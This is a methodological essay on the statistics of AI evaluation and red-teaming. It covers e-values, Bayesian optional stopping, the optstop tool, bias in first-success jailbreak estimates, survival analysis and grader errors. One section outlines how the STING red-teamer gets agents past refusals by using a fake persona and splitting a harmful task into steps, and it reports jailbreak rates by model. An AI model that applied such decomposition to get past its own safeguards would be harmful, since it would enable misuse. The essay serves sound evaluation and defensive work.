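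Choosing questions cleverly may not be necessary. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) used the records of earlier models to decide which questions to ask a new one. In simulations with 500 questions, choosing at random was competitive and sometimes better. When a selection rule gives a question a tiny chance of being picked, its answer has to count heavily if it is picked. A bettor then has to stake less at each step to avoid bankruptcy, and her evidence grows more slowly. The tests were synthetic, so selection might help more on a real benchmark.

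Sometimes there is too little data to settle a comparison. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared four ways of getting answers from a model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. The leader changed with the task and the deadline, but the largest e-value was 3.675, well short of 20. It came from a comparison in which the two methods gave different results on only three of 120 prompts. Even if all three had favoured the same method, the best possible bets would have doubled the bettor's money three times, giving an e-value of only 8.

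### When the red-teamer learns between attempts

The examples so far assume a constant p, but a red-teamer who learns from her failures will attack differently on attempt 80 than on attempt 1. The e-value remains valid if "p is at most 1%" means that every attack she chooses has at most a 1% chance of success, given what she has learned so far. Under that hypothesis, each bet is fair at best, however she picks the next attack.

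An e-value of 20 is then evidence that at least one of her attacks had a better than 1% chance of succeeding. It doesn't identify the attack or its success rate. It also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see the output, because she was looking for weak spots.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for auditors who choose which groups of cases to test as they go. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the model meets a minimum score in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. At each step she picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will get it wrong. She doesn't have to list the groups beforehand.

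Suppose the minimum score is 83% and she bets on 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 2.2 and each right answer by 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row take her wealth past 20, but if she first uses ten attempts on groups where the model does well, it falls to about 0.06. Zhou and colleagues therefore let her divide her dollar among many possible starting times, keeping some of it back until she has learned where to look. Combined with bets that adapt to the results, this was the most likely of the adaptive methods they tested to detect a failure.

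In a simulation on science questions, an auditor who already knew which group was weak could reject the hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the category labels.

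Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group by the end of a set budget. Rejecting it means the model passed this particular audit. In their simulations, models with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor followed a weak, fixed sampling plan. A pass supports a general claim of safety only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. The auditor can stop early to report a failure, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no method valid at every stopping time can give a useful pass before the budget is used up, since she might still find a failure on her remaining attempts.

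### What still breaks the guarantee

These methods let the evaluator choose when to stop, but not what to test after seeing the results. Suppose she gets two successes in 15 attempts, and her planned bet on a 5% success rate gives an e-value of 15. Switching the bet to 13%, the observed rate, would raise it to 32, but that value isn't valid because she chose the rate using the same results.

Choosing which topic to report after seeing the results is just as harmful. If a red-teamer runs separate tests on ten unrelated topics and reports only the largest e-value, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 40%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 200 limits it to 5%. Gao's study included 72 comparisons, so the threshold for the whole set was 1,440. A red-teamer who notices a suspicious topic halfway through can still test it properly by starting a new e-value and counting only later attempts.

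Grader error causes a different problem, because the guarantee applies to what the grader counts as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the e-value will reach 20 within 200 attempts 92% of the time, even if the model never produces the harmful output. Running more attempts only strengthens this false evidence. Real graders can disagree by far more than 5%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when the grader looked for keywords and 2.7% when another model judged the responses.

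Confidence sequences for sampling from a fixed set of questions assume that the questions are drawn in random order. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed order on public benchmark results, 20.8% of the verdicts were wrong. Pilditch points out that Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations, doesn't shuffle the questions unless the evaluator turns that option on.

Related attempts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten prompts are rewordings of one request, the first success makes further successes more likely, so the evaluator can't bet on each prompt as if it were an independent attempt with the same odds. One solution is to score the whole group as a single result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* likewise limits its guarantee to scores that meet its conditions on dependence, such as results from independent blocks.

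Finally, the model itself may change, for example if the provider updates it mid-run. An e-value of 20 is still evidence against the claim that p was at most 1% on every attempt, but it doesn't show which version exceeded 1%. The problem is worse for a confidence sequence for a single p, because there is no longer a single p for it to contain. Even if the model is unchanged, its scores may not repeat exactly. When Wang and colleagues re-ran part of one round with randomness set to zero, about 6% of the scores changed. Their guarantee covers the scores they recorded the first time, so a verdict on a version that only just qualified could change on a second run.

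## Stopping when a Bayesian estimate is precise enough

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator stop whenever she likes, but its intervals are wider than those from a fixed run. Many Bayesians think she can stop whenever she likes without accepting wider intervals. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p is before the run. The evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood of her results and rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. This gives the posterior, which expresses how plausible each value is after the run. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

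The stopping rule changes the likelihood only by a constant factor, which the rescaling removes. Two successes in 40 attempts therefore give the same posterior whether she had planned 40 attempts or stopped because the rate had reached 5%. AISI's optstop tool is based on this argument and ends an evaluation once its credible intervals are narrow enough. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover every kind of error an evaluator might care about.

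### Why a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

The British statistician George Barnard proposed in 1947 that the reason for stopping has no bearing on what the data show. According to Berger and Wolpert, he disliked letting an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions. They add that if the experimenter died without recording the stopping rule, it would be odd to have to guess it before analysing the data. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, thought the idea "patently wrong" when he heard it from Barnard in 1952, but ten years later he could scarcely believe that anyone still resisted it.

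In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle, which implies that the stopping rule is irrelevant, from two premises that most statisticians accept. One is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that took place matters. The other is that a summary containing all the information about p can replace the full data. But Barnard came to support only a limited version of the principle, and Birnbaum ended up close to rejecting it.

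Critics reply that an experimenter could exploit a Bayesian's indifference to the stopping rule by sampling until her 95% interval excludes zero. A Bayesian with a flat prior would then exclude zero too, even if it is the true value. Berger and Wolpert accept this, but answer that anyone who thinks zero is plausible should give it a probability of its own in the prior. If that probability is one half, zero can still be more probable than not after 10,000 observations whose average is three standard errors away from it.

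### Two questions about the same run

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models. Half of them produce a harmful output in 1% of attempts and the other half in 5%. She knows this, so she starts each run at even odds. After every attempt, she multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by the same factors as in Wald's test. She flags the model as soon as the odds reach 9 to 1, a posterior probability of 90%, and stops after 100 attempts if they never do. This means she flags a model if its second harmful output comes by attempt 26, its third by attempt 66 or its fourth by attempt 100.

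| | Watching every attempt | One look after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% models flagged, out of 500 | 398 | 371 |
| 1% models flagged, out of 500 | 26 | 9 |
| Share of flagged models that are 5% models | 94% | 98% |

The Bayesian asks how likely a flagged model is to be a 5% model. The evaluator put this probability at 90% or more each time, and she was right under both plans. A run that ends with its fourth success on attempt 100 gets a probability of 92% whichever plan led her to stop there.

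A model with a rate of 1% gets flagged 5.2% of the time if the evaluator checks after every attempt and 1.8% of the time if she checks once, so the stopping rule nearly triples the developer's risk. The evaluator's earlier figure is also correct, but it averages over the mix of models she expected to meet instead of holding p at 1%.

The Bayesian answer also depends on the assumed mix of models being right. Suppose the worse models have a rate of 2%, but she tests for 5%. She still reports a probability of at least 90% for every model she flags, but only 81% of the flagged models are the worse kind. If she looked only once, after 100 attempts, 88% would be. The wrong assumption does harm under both plans, but it does more when she stops early.

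### When the prior is only a convenience

In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) object mainly to this sensitivity to the prior. They were responding to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had simulated experiments that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1. Rouder drew the true effects from the prior and found that the stated odds were accurate. De Heide and Grünwald confirmed his result, then fixed the true effect at one plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. The stated odds were now somewhat off with a fixed number of observations and much worse with early stopping, and they overstated the evidence in the runs that stopped early.

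Rouder's check is the right one for somebody who believes her prior. De Heide and Grünwald suggest finding out whether she does by offering her a bet. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for success rates, puts ten times as much probability within one point of 0% or 100% as it puts between 49% and 51%. Somebody who believed it would accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the true rate is in either of the extreme ranges and loses a dollar if it is in the middle one. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use this prior for testing.

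Another problem with Jeffreys' prior is that its formula depends on the stopping rule, so even a Bayesian has to know the rule to use it. For one success in 100 attempts, the posterior mean of the success rate is 1.5% if the evaluator fixed the 100 attempts in advance and 1.0% if she planned to stop at the first success.

De Heide and Grünwald therefore distinguish several senses in which a method can "handle" optional stopping. It may give the same answer whatever the stopping rule, which requires a prior that doesn't depend on the design. It may be accurate on average over the prior, which is useful if the prior is realistic. Or it may limit false positives at a fixed value of p, as an e-value does. Some Bayesian tests do all of these, including the one in the example above, because it tests a single value of p and its odds are an e-value. According to Patra and Jha, Bayesian probabilities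 are consistent given the model and the prior, but only as good as those inputs.

In practice, an AI evaluator should simulate the stopping rule at the values of p that matter, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and count how often it leads to a wrong conclusion. An evaluator who needs a guarantee at every value of p should use a confidence sequence instead.

### How optstop works

Pilditch designed optstop for evaluations that try each item (a question or task) several times. It can stop repeating an item once that item's success rate is estimated precisely enough, and it can end a whole group of items, usually those for one model on one benchmark, once their average success rate is estimated precisely enough.

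Both levels matter because repeating an item can add less information than trying a new one. Suppose a model always passes half of all possible questions and always fails the rest. An evaluator tries 200 questions ten times each. If she treats the 2,000 results as independent, she gets a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the repetitions add no information, so the standard error of her score as an estimate for the wider pool of questions is 3.5 points. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *HiBayES*, an earlier AISI framework for analysing evaluations, that statistical models produce overconfident conclusions when they ignore the nesting of attempts within questions.

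Their remedy, which optstop also uses, is a hierarchical model. For pass-or-fail items it has the form

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

Here pᵢ is the success rate on item i, μ sets the rate for a typical item, σ measures how much items differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The model estimates μ and σ from all the items together. It pulls the estimate for an item with few attempts towards the average and leaves an item with many attempts close to its own results. This suits a run with early stopping, where some items get far more attempts than others.

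The default prior at this level is fixed, so the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. But the prior was chosen for convenience, and de Heide and Grünwald worry about priors of that kind. It is centred on a success rate of 50% and gives only about a 0.1% probability that a typical item's rate is 1% or lower. For numerical reasons, the program also keeps every item's rate above 0.25%, so it can't correctly estimate the rate of an output that appears once in a thousand attempts. A red team looking for rare outputs should at least change the prior, which the software allows.

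For single items, optstop adjusts the prior to fit the results so far. Pilditch acknowledges that the argument about stopping rules doesn't strictly apply there, but says that the adjustment fades as attempts accumulate and that the most consequential decisions are made at the group level.

At each level, two rules can end the sampling:

- **Precision.** The credible interval, 97% by default, is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A width of 0.05 means 2.5 percentage points either way.
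- **Stabilisation.** The interval has almost stopped narrowing. The program fits a straight line to the most recent widths, 15 of them by default, and stops if the slope is close to zero and isn't getting steeper.

If neither rule applies, the run continues to its planned end. The stabilisation rule is a fallback for noisy results that would take too long to reach the chosen width. An interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so in any long run its width eventually changes little with each new attempt. Near a 50% pass rate, going from 1,000 attempts to 1,010 narrows the interval by only half a percent of its width, but going to 4,000 would halve it. AISI therefore overstates what the rule detects when it says that more data would add nothing.

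### Why early failures look precise

Stopping at a set interval width is safer than stopping on a favourable result because it doesn't depend on which result the evaluator wants. The developer and the critic, who each stopped when they liked the rate, would have reported the same average if they had both stopped at the same width.

That average can still be wrong, because an interval is narrower when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the true rate is 5%. A run that starts with too few successes has a narrow interval and stops before later attempts can correct it, while a run that starts with too many has a wider interval and continues. The rule therefore tends to preserve errors towards 0% or 100% and correct errors towards 50%.

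The effect is strongest when the run has had no successes. Under optstop's formula for a single item, without its safeguard for rare successes, the interval falls below 5 points after 58 failures in a row. Reaching the same width at a pass rate near 50% takes about 1,900 attempts. If a model produces a harmful output in 1% of attempts, 56% of runs would stop after 58 attempts without having found one.

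The interval in those runs goes from about 0% to 5%, so it contains the true rate. But a width of 5 points, though precise for a pass rate of 50%, is very imprecise for a rare output. The interval is consistent with a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts and also with one that misbehaves once in 25.

Pilditch uses a caution factor to avoid stopping too soon. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. The single item would then need 295 failures in a row, which a model with p = 0.01 produces only 5% of the time. The factor does not determine how many clean attempts are needed to support a claim of safety.

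In a test on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the factor stopped after 120 of 2,000 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With the factor, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The early estimate was too high, probably because the prior, centred on 50%, still influenced it heavily. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 attempts and added little accuracy.

However, Pilditch ran this test with the factor set to apply to estimates below 10%, rather than the default 1%. With the default setting, the same run might well have stopped at 120 attempts, because its estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to activate the factor. An evaluator who expects rare successes should raise this threshold.

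### The test in nine settings

Pilditch tested the whole system with three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) at low, medium and high levels of performance. Eight of the nine settings had 200 items and the other had 198, all with 10 repetitions. He completed every run and noted where optstop would have stopped it with a target width of 0.05.

Stopping this way would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pooled analysis estimated the average difference (full score minus shortened score) at +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. When the nine settings were analysed separately, three were too noisy to confirm that the difference was negligible.

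These results show that many evaluations are longer than they need to be for a precision of 2.5 points, but they are weaker evidence for the stopping method itself. The shortened run is part of the full run, so the two scores share some of the same random error. Pilditch also checked plain averages from fixed runs of the same lengths, and for pass-or-fail and continuous scores these came within 0.017 of the full result. An evaluator who had guessed the right length in advance would have done about as well as one using optstop, which removes the need to guess.

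The savings also depend on how large the original evaluation was meant to be, and an agent evaluation with 20 expensive tasks has much less to cut. None of the nine settings involved agents. Six used the same writing benchmark and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different limits on answer length.

Two of the safeguards did not affect the results. The lowest pass rate was about 5%, so the caution factor never applied. The stabilisation rule, at its default settings, wouldn't have ended any of the runs, and Pilditch's separate test of it used a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default.

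Like confidence sequences for a fixed set of questions, optstop assumes that the items come in a random order. When Pilditch replayed each setting in 15 shuffled orders, the pass-or-fail and continuous estimates barely moved. But the savings on rubric scores, which had been between 57% and 92%, rose to at least 95%, so a single figure for those savings means little. For rubrics, optstop also bases its interval on the most common score, so the interval doesn't apply to the average score.

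### Intervals that are too narrow

In a separate simulation without early stopping, Pilditch generated pass-or-fail results for 20, 50 or 100 items, with ten attempts at each. The items' success rates varied around a known average. Nominal 94% intervals contained that average only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to small samples, differences between items and the model's indirect way of estimating the average.

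Most of the shortfall arises because the interval describes the average over the items tested, but the simulation compared it with the average of the population those items came from. In this simulation, chance in the choice of items and chance in the attempts contribute equally to the error. An interval that allows only for chance in the attempts should therefore contain the population average about 82% of the time, which is close to what Pilditch found.

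The same gap should appear when optstop ends a run before reaching every item. In one of the nine settings, it would have stopped after 54 of the 200 items. The score was still accurate, but the interval did not account for the 146 items left unattempted. An evaluator who wants to describe the whole benchmark can reduce this problem by requiring at least one attempt at every item before stopping.

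### Introducing it gradually

AISI recommends adopting optstop in three steps. The evaluator first applies it to an evaluation she has already finished and compares the shortened result with the full one. She then runs a new evaluation in shadow mode, which lets it continue to its planned end while optstop records where it would have stopped. She lets optstop stop live runs only after she is satisfied with those results. The program logs each decision and the reason for it, so she can check a claimed saving afterwards.

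Live runs can go slightly past the stopping point because some attempts are already under way when it is reached. In one of Pilditch's tests, shadow mode indicated a stop at attempt 247, and the live run ended at 259.

Agreement on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence about rare outputs, so a red team should also use shadow mode on a task where the model succeeds about 1% of the time. The most useful number is the count of successes that came after optstop would have stopped. If the first success often comes after that point, the team needs a narrower target width or a higher trigger for the caution factor before it goes live.

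## Estimating from runs that stop at the first success

Red-teamers often keep attacking until something works and then stop. One of the three evaluators introduced at the start did this, got her first harmful output on attempt 30, and reported a rate of 3.3% for a model whose true rate is 1%. When a run stops at the first success, dividing one by the number of attempts overestimates the true rate on average, and by a larger factor the rarer the output is.

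### How far 1/N overstates the rate

Let N be the attempt on which the first success comes. N equals n if n − 1 attempts fail and the next one succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. To get the average reported rate over many such runs, multiply each possible report, 1/n, by its probability and add up:

average of 1/N = Σ (1/n) · p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = p/(1 − p) · Σ (1 − p)ⁿ/n = −p ln p / (1 − p)

The last step uses the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … = −ln(1 − x), with x = 1 − p.

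| True p | Average of 1/N | Average divided by p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.69% | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.092% | 9.2 |

The number of attempts is unbiased, averaging exactly 100 at p = 0.01. Converting it to a rate introduces bias, because a success on the first attempt gives a rate of 100%, 99 percentage points too high, while a success on attempt 500 gives 0.2%, only 0.8 points too low. About 10% of runs succeed within the first ten attempts, and they account for about 60% of the average reported rate. A typical run is much less wrong than that average suggests, since half of all runs succeed by attempt 69 and the median reported rate is about 1.4%.

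The bias also shrinks the relative differences between models. A model with p = 0.01 misbehaves ten times as often as one with p = 0.001, but their average reported rates differ by a factor of only 6.7.

### Correcting the estimate

Adding up the successes and attempts from many runs before calculating the rate reduces the bias, but averaging the runs' separate rates doesn't, because every rate has the same bias. Suppose ten evaluators each try the same prompt until it works, and succeed on attempts 8, 15, 30, 41, 69, 95, 120, 160, 190 and 272. Their ten rates average 3.0%, but together they had ten successes in 1,000 attempts, or 1.0%.

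The pooled rate is still slightly high. With ten runs and p = 0.01 it averages about 1.1%. J. B. S. Haldane published an exact correction in 1945, for runs that stop at the r-th success instead of the first. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits him with both this stopping rule and the estimate:

p ≈ (r − 1) / (N − 1)

The last attempt is always a success because the run stops at a success, so the formula leaves it out of both counts. The ten runs above are equivalent to a single run that stopped at its tenth success, so the estimate is 9/999, or 0.90%.

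The estimate (r − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased. The r-th success comes on attempt n with probability C(n − 1, r − 1) · pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) gives in an equivalent form. Multiplying this by the estimate turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2), leaving p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th success comes on attempt n − 1. Over all n, those probabilities add up to 1, so the average estimate is p.

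Unlike fixing the number of attempts, stopping at a fixed number of successes, r, keeps the relative error nearly the same for all small p. With r = 10, the estimate falls within a factor of two of the truth about 97% of the time, whether p is 1% or 0.01%. Mendo notes that guarantees of this kind are possible for every p once r is at least 3, and *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) investigates how much confidence any such estimate can guarantee. The drawback is that the number of attempts has no upper limit. Ten successes take 1,000 attempts on average at p = 1% and 100,000 at p = 0.01%.

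Haldane's formula is no use to someone who stopped at the very first success, because r − 1 is then zero. The only unbiased estimate from such a run is 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, which is absurd. She should report an interval instead. For a first success on attempt N, an exact 95% interval runs

from 1 − 0.975^(1/N) to 1 − 0.025^(1/(N − 1))

The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which the first success would have only a 2.5% probability of coming by attempt N, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have the same probability of coming on attempt N or later. If the first success comes on attempt 40, the interval is about 0.06% to 9%, so the top is over 140 times the bottom. Reporting only the single figure of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, hides this range.

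Pooling goes wrong if the runs used different prompts. Suppose one prompt has p = 0.1 and another has p = 0.001, so their average is about 5%. A team that attacks each until it breaks will spend around 10 attempts on the first and 1,000 on the second, so the pooled rate is about 2 in 1,010, or 0.2%. That figure correctly describes the attacker's effort per broken prompt, but it is a very poor estimate of how often a single attempt works on a prompt chosen at random. A team that wants to estimate that average should make the same number of attempts at every prompt, or continue to at least the second success on each and average Haldane's estimates.

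### Runs that end without a success

Many runs end because the evaluator runs out of time or money before any attempt succeeds. Statisticians call such a run censored. The evaluator knows only that a success would have taken more time or money than she spent.

Leaving out censored runs brings back the bias that pooling removed. Suppose 100 evaluators each attack a model with p = 0.01 and give up after 50 failures. About 40 will succeed, after 23 attempts on average, and about 60 will not. The successful runs alone give a rate of 4.3%. Adding the failed runs gives roughly 40 successes in 3,950 attempts, or 1%. Treating each censored run as a success on attempt 50 is also wrong, because it gives an average of 39.5 attempts per success when the true figure is 100.

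The attempts in failed runs belong in the total because they contribute to the likelihood. A run that succeeds on attempt n contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and a censored run of c attempts contributes (1 − p)ᶜ. The product over all runs is p to the power of the number of successes, times (1 − p) to the power of the number of failed attempts, which is largest when p equals total successes divided by total attempts. If no run has succeeded, the estimate is zero and only an upper limit is informative.

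Human red-teamers rarely make countable attempts, so teams usually record hours. The equivalent estimate is total discoveries divided by total hours, including the hours of people who found nothing. Suppose five experts attack a model. Three find a jailbreak, after 1, 3 and 6 hours. The other two find none, one leaving after 4 hours for another project and the other stopping after 8. That makes three discoveries in 22 hours, or one every 7.3 hours. Dropping the two unsuccessful experts would give one every 3.3 hours. With only three discoveries, a 95% interval is wide, from roughly 2.5 to 36 hours per discovery.

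A rate per hour assumes that the chance of a discovery stays the same over time. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool from medical statistics, does not need that assumption. It produces a survival curve, which shows the share of runs expected to be still unsuccessful after each length of time. At each discovery, the curve falls from its current height by the fraction of the experts still working who succeeded. After 1 hour, one of five succeeds and the curve falls to 80%. After 3 hours, one of the remaining four succeeds and it falls by a quarter, to 60%. One expert leaves for the other project after 4 hours, so she is counted up to that point and not afterwards. At 6 hours, one of the remaining two succeeds and the curve falls by half, to 30%.

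Both methods require that the reason for stopping be unrelated to how close the run was to success. This holds when an expert is reassigned, but not when she gives up because the model seems unbreakable. Treating an expert who gave up as if she had run out of time makes the model look weaker than it is.

The chance of success often changes during a search. In a pool of many prompts, the easy ones break first, so a rate measured in the first hour overstates the rate in the tenth. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which used 10,000 altered versions of each prompt, the pooled curve fell more slowly than an exponential until only the hardest prompt was left, then followed that prompt's curve. With few prompts this happens early, so a forecast for a very patient attacker can depend on a single prompt.

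### Time to first jailbreak as survival data

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents that can call tools. The paper's automated red-teamer, STING, invents an innocent-looking persona, splits a harmful task into steps, and talks the target through them, rewording its requests when the target refuses. Other models judge whether each step is complete, and an attempt succeeds if every step is.

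The test set had 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, making 176 requests. Each request got up to ten attempts of at most ten turns. A run stopped at its first success, and a run with ten failures counted as censored. Talokar and colleagues tested five models in English and three of them also in six other languages.

Within ten attempts, STING broke about 85% of the requests against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dropping the censored runs would remove 71% of the runs against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 15% of those against Qwen3-Next, so the most resistant model would lose most of the evidence in its favour.

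Talokar and colleagues measure both how many requests are broken and how quickly. They add up the share broken within the first attempt, the first two attempts, and so on up to ten, and call the sum Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. A model with half of its requests broken after ten attempts would score 5 if every success came on the first attempt and 0.5 if every success came on the tenth. The five models ranked similarly on this measure and on a separate score for how much of each harmful task the agent carried out.

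Their language comparison uses the hazard, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. They fitted a Cox model, in which each task has its own baseline hazard and changing the language multiplies it by a constant. For Qwen3-Next, Telugu multiplied the hazard by between 0.44 and 0.74 compared with English, which made the model harder to break. For Gemini 3 Flash, Urdu multiplied it by between 1.18 and 2.08. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. Only the Telugu and Urdu intervals would still exclude 1 after correcting for 18 comparisons. Earlier work on chatbots had found that languages with less training data were consistently easier to attack, but these results do not support the same conclusion for agents.

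The four wordings of a task are closely related, so the confidence bands around the curves are probably too narrow. Every unsuccessful run lasted the full ten attempts, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate at each attempt is just the share of requests broken up to that point. The method would have mattered more if some unsuccessful runs had ended sooner. Talokar and colleagues report that STING doubled Qwen3-Next's harmful-task score compared with sending the request once. That compares the best of up to ten attempts with a single attempt, so some of the gain comes from repetition.

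A Cox model still assumes that the language has the same effect on the first attempt as on the tenth. An evaluator with enough data can relax this assumption or estimate the hazard at each step directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) takes the second approach for agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. It uses a logistic regression with a separate term for each step, so the hazard can rise or fall during an episode.

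### The 40-fold rise in expert time

A widely quoted figure from the AI Security Institute (AISI) for how much harder it has become to break a model's safeguards comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert searched each model for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in the area of biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one. A UK government press release of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

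AISI describes one discovery for each time it reports. That is very little evidence if discovery times vary as widely as the number of attempts to a first success. The continuous version of that number's distribution is the exponential, which describes a search with a constant chance of success per minute. If two models are equally hard and both times are exponential, the later search takes at least x times as long as the earlier one with probability 1/(1 + x). For x = 40 that is 2.4%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the result only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance.

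The size of the improvement is much less certain. The observed ratio is more than 39 times the true ratio in 2.5% of cases, and less than 1/39 of it in another 2.5%. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from 40/39 to 40 × 39, or about 1 to 1,560. With the same observed ratio but five independent discoveries per model, the interval would run from 11 to 149, and with ten, from 16 to 99.

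Search times may vary less than an exponential distribution implies, since an expert works through a plan. If their standard deviation were half their mean instead of equal to it, the interval from one discovery per model would be about 9 to 177. That would establish a large improvement, but nobody can check the assumption with only one time per model.

The two searches also involved different tasks, since the expert found and applied an already public vulnerability for the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies says the team already knew the attack it used in the 10-minute case, and he calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". If nobody had published that attack, the earlier model might have taken hours too. But Davies also says his team's methods keep improving, which would shorten the later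 search and make the 40-fold figure too low.

The figure also does not describe safeguards in general. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, so a gap between two unnamed models could partly reflect a difference between their developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that progress can look rapid or muted depending on which systems and categories one measures. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* restricts the claim to biological misuse and two particular models, but the press release omits that restriction.

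Safeguards probably did improve, because some companies had added monitoring and extra training aimed at exactly these requests. The two times are consistent with that improvement, but they can't support a growth rate, so 40-fold every six months is not a sound basis for a forecast.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later comparison by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, measures cost instead of time. The cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four models. Every attack failed on two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. The costs for these two are censored, so the true spread could be far larger.

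When attacks succeed, finding more jailbreaks gives a steadier average cost, but only if they are separate discoveries. FAR.AI's basic measure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the method, notes that an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and that this average doesn't distinguish new jailbreaks from minor variants of an old one. If the first jailbreak costs $1,000 and 99 variants then cost $10 each, the average is about $20, even though an attacker would have had to spend $1,000 to find the first. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak.

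### When the first success is a grader's mistake

A run that stops at the first success really stops at the first result that the grader accepts. Suppose p is 0.001, and the grader recognises every real success but also wrongly accepts 0.5% of failures. The probability that the first accepted result is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The false alarms also shorten the search, from 1,000 attempts on average to 167. If the evaluator then reports 1/N, her average report will be 3.1%, which is 31 times the true rate.

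Showing with 95% confidence that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 harmless responses with no errors. FAR.AI had people check its grader on responses from three models. The grader made no mistakes on 100 harmless responses from Claude Opus 4.7, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it counted 4 of 87 harmless responses as harmful and missed 21 of 85 harmful ones.

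Many graders are far worse. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks and responses from Garak, a popular testing tool, and changed only the grader. Garak's own grader and a language model disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in their own red-teaming in *Agentic Security*. Their software reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. They recommend passing every accepted result to a second judge. Suppose that judge accepts 85% of real successes and 10% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first grader's. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that a result is real by 8.5. In the example above, the odds rise from 1:5 to 1.7:1, which raises the probability from 17% to 63%. More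 than a third of the results that pass both checks are still false, so a person should read the transcript before anyone publishes an existence claim.

The independence matters because, as Noumi and colleagues calculate, a second judge that only repeats the first one's errors adds nothing. Two prompts to the same model tend to produce the same mistakes.

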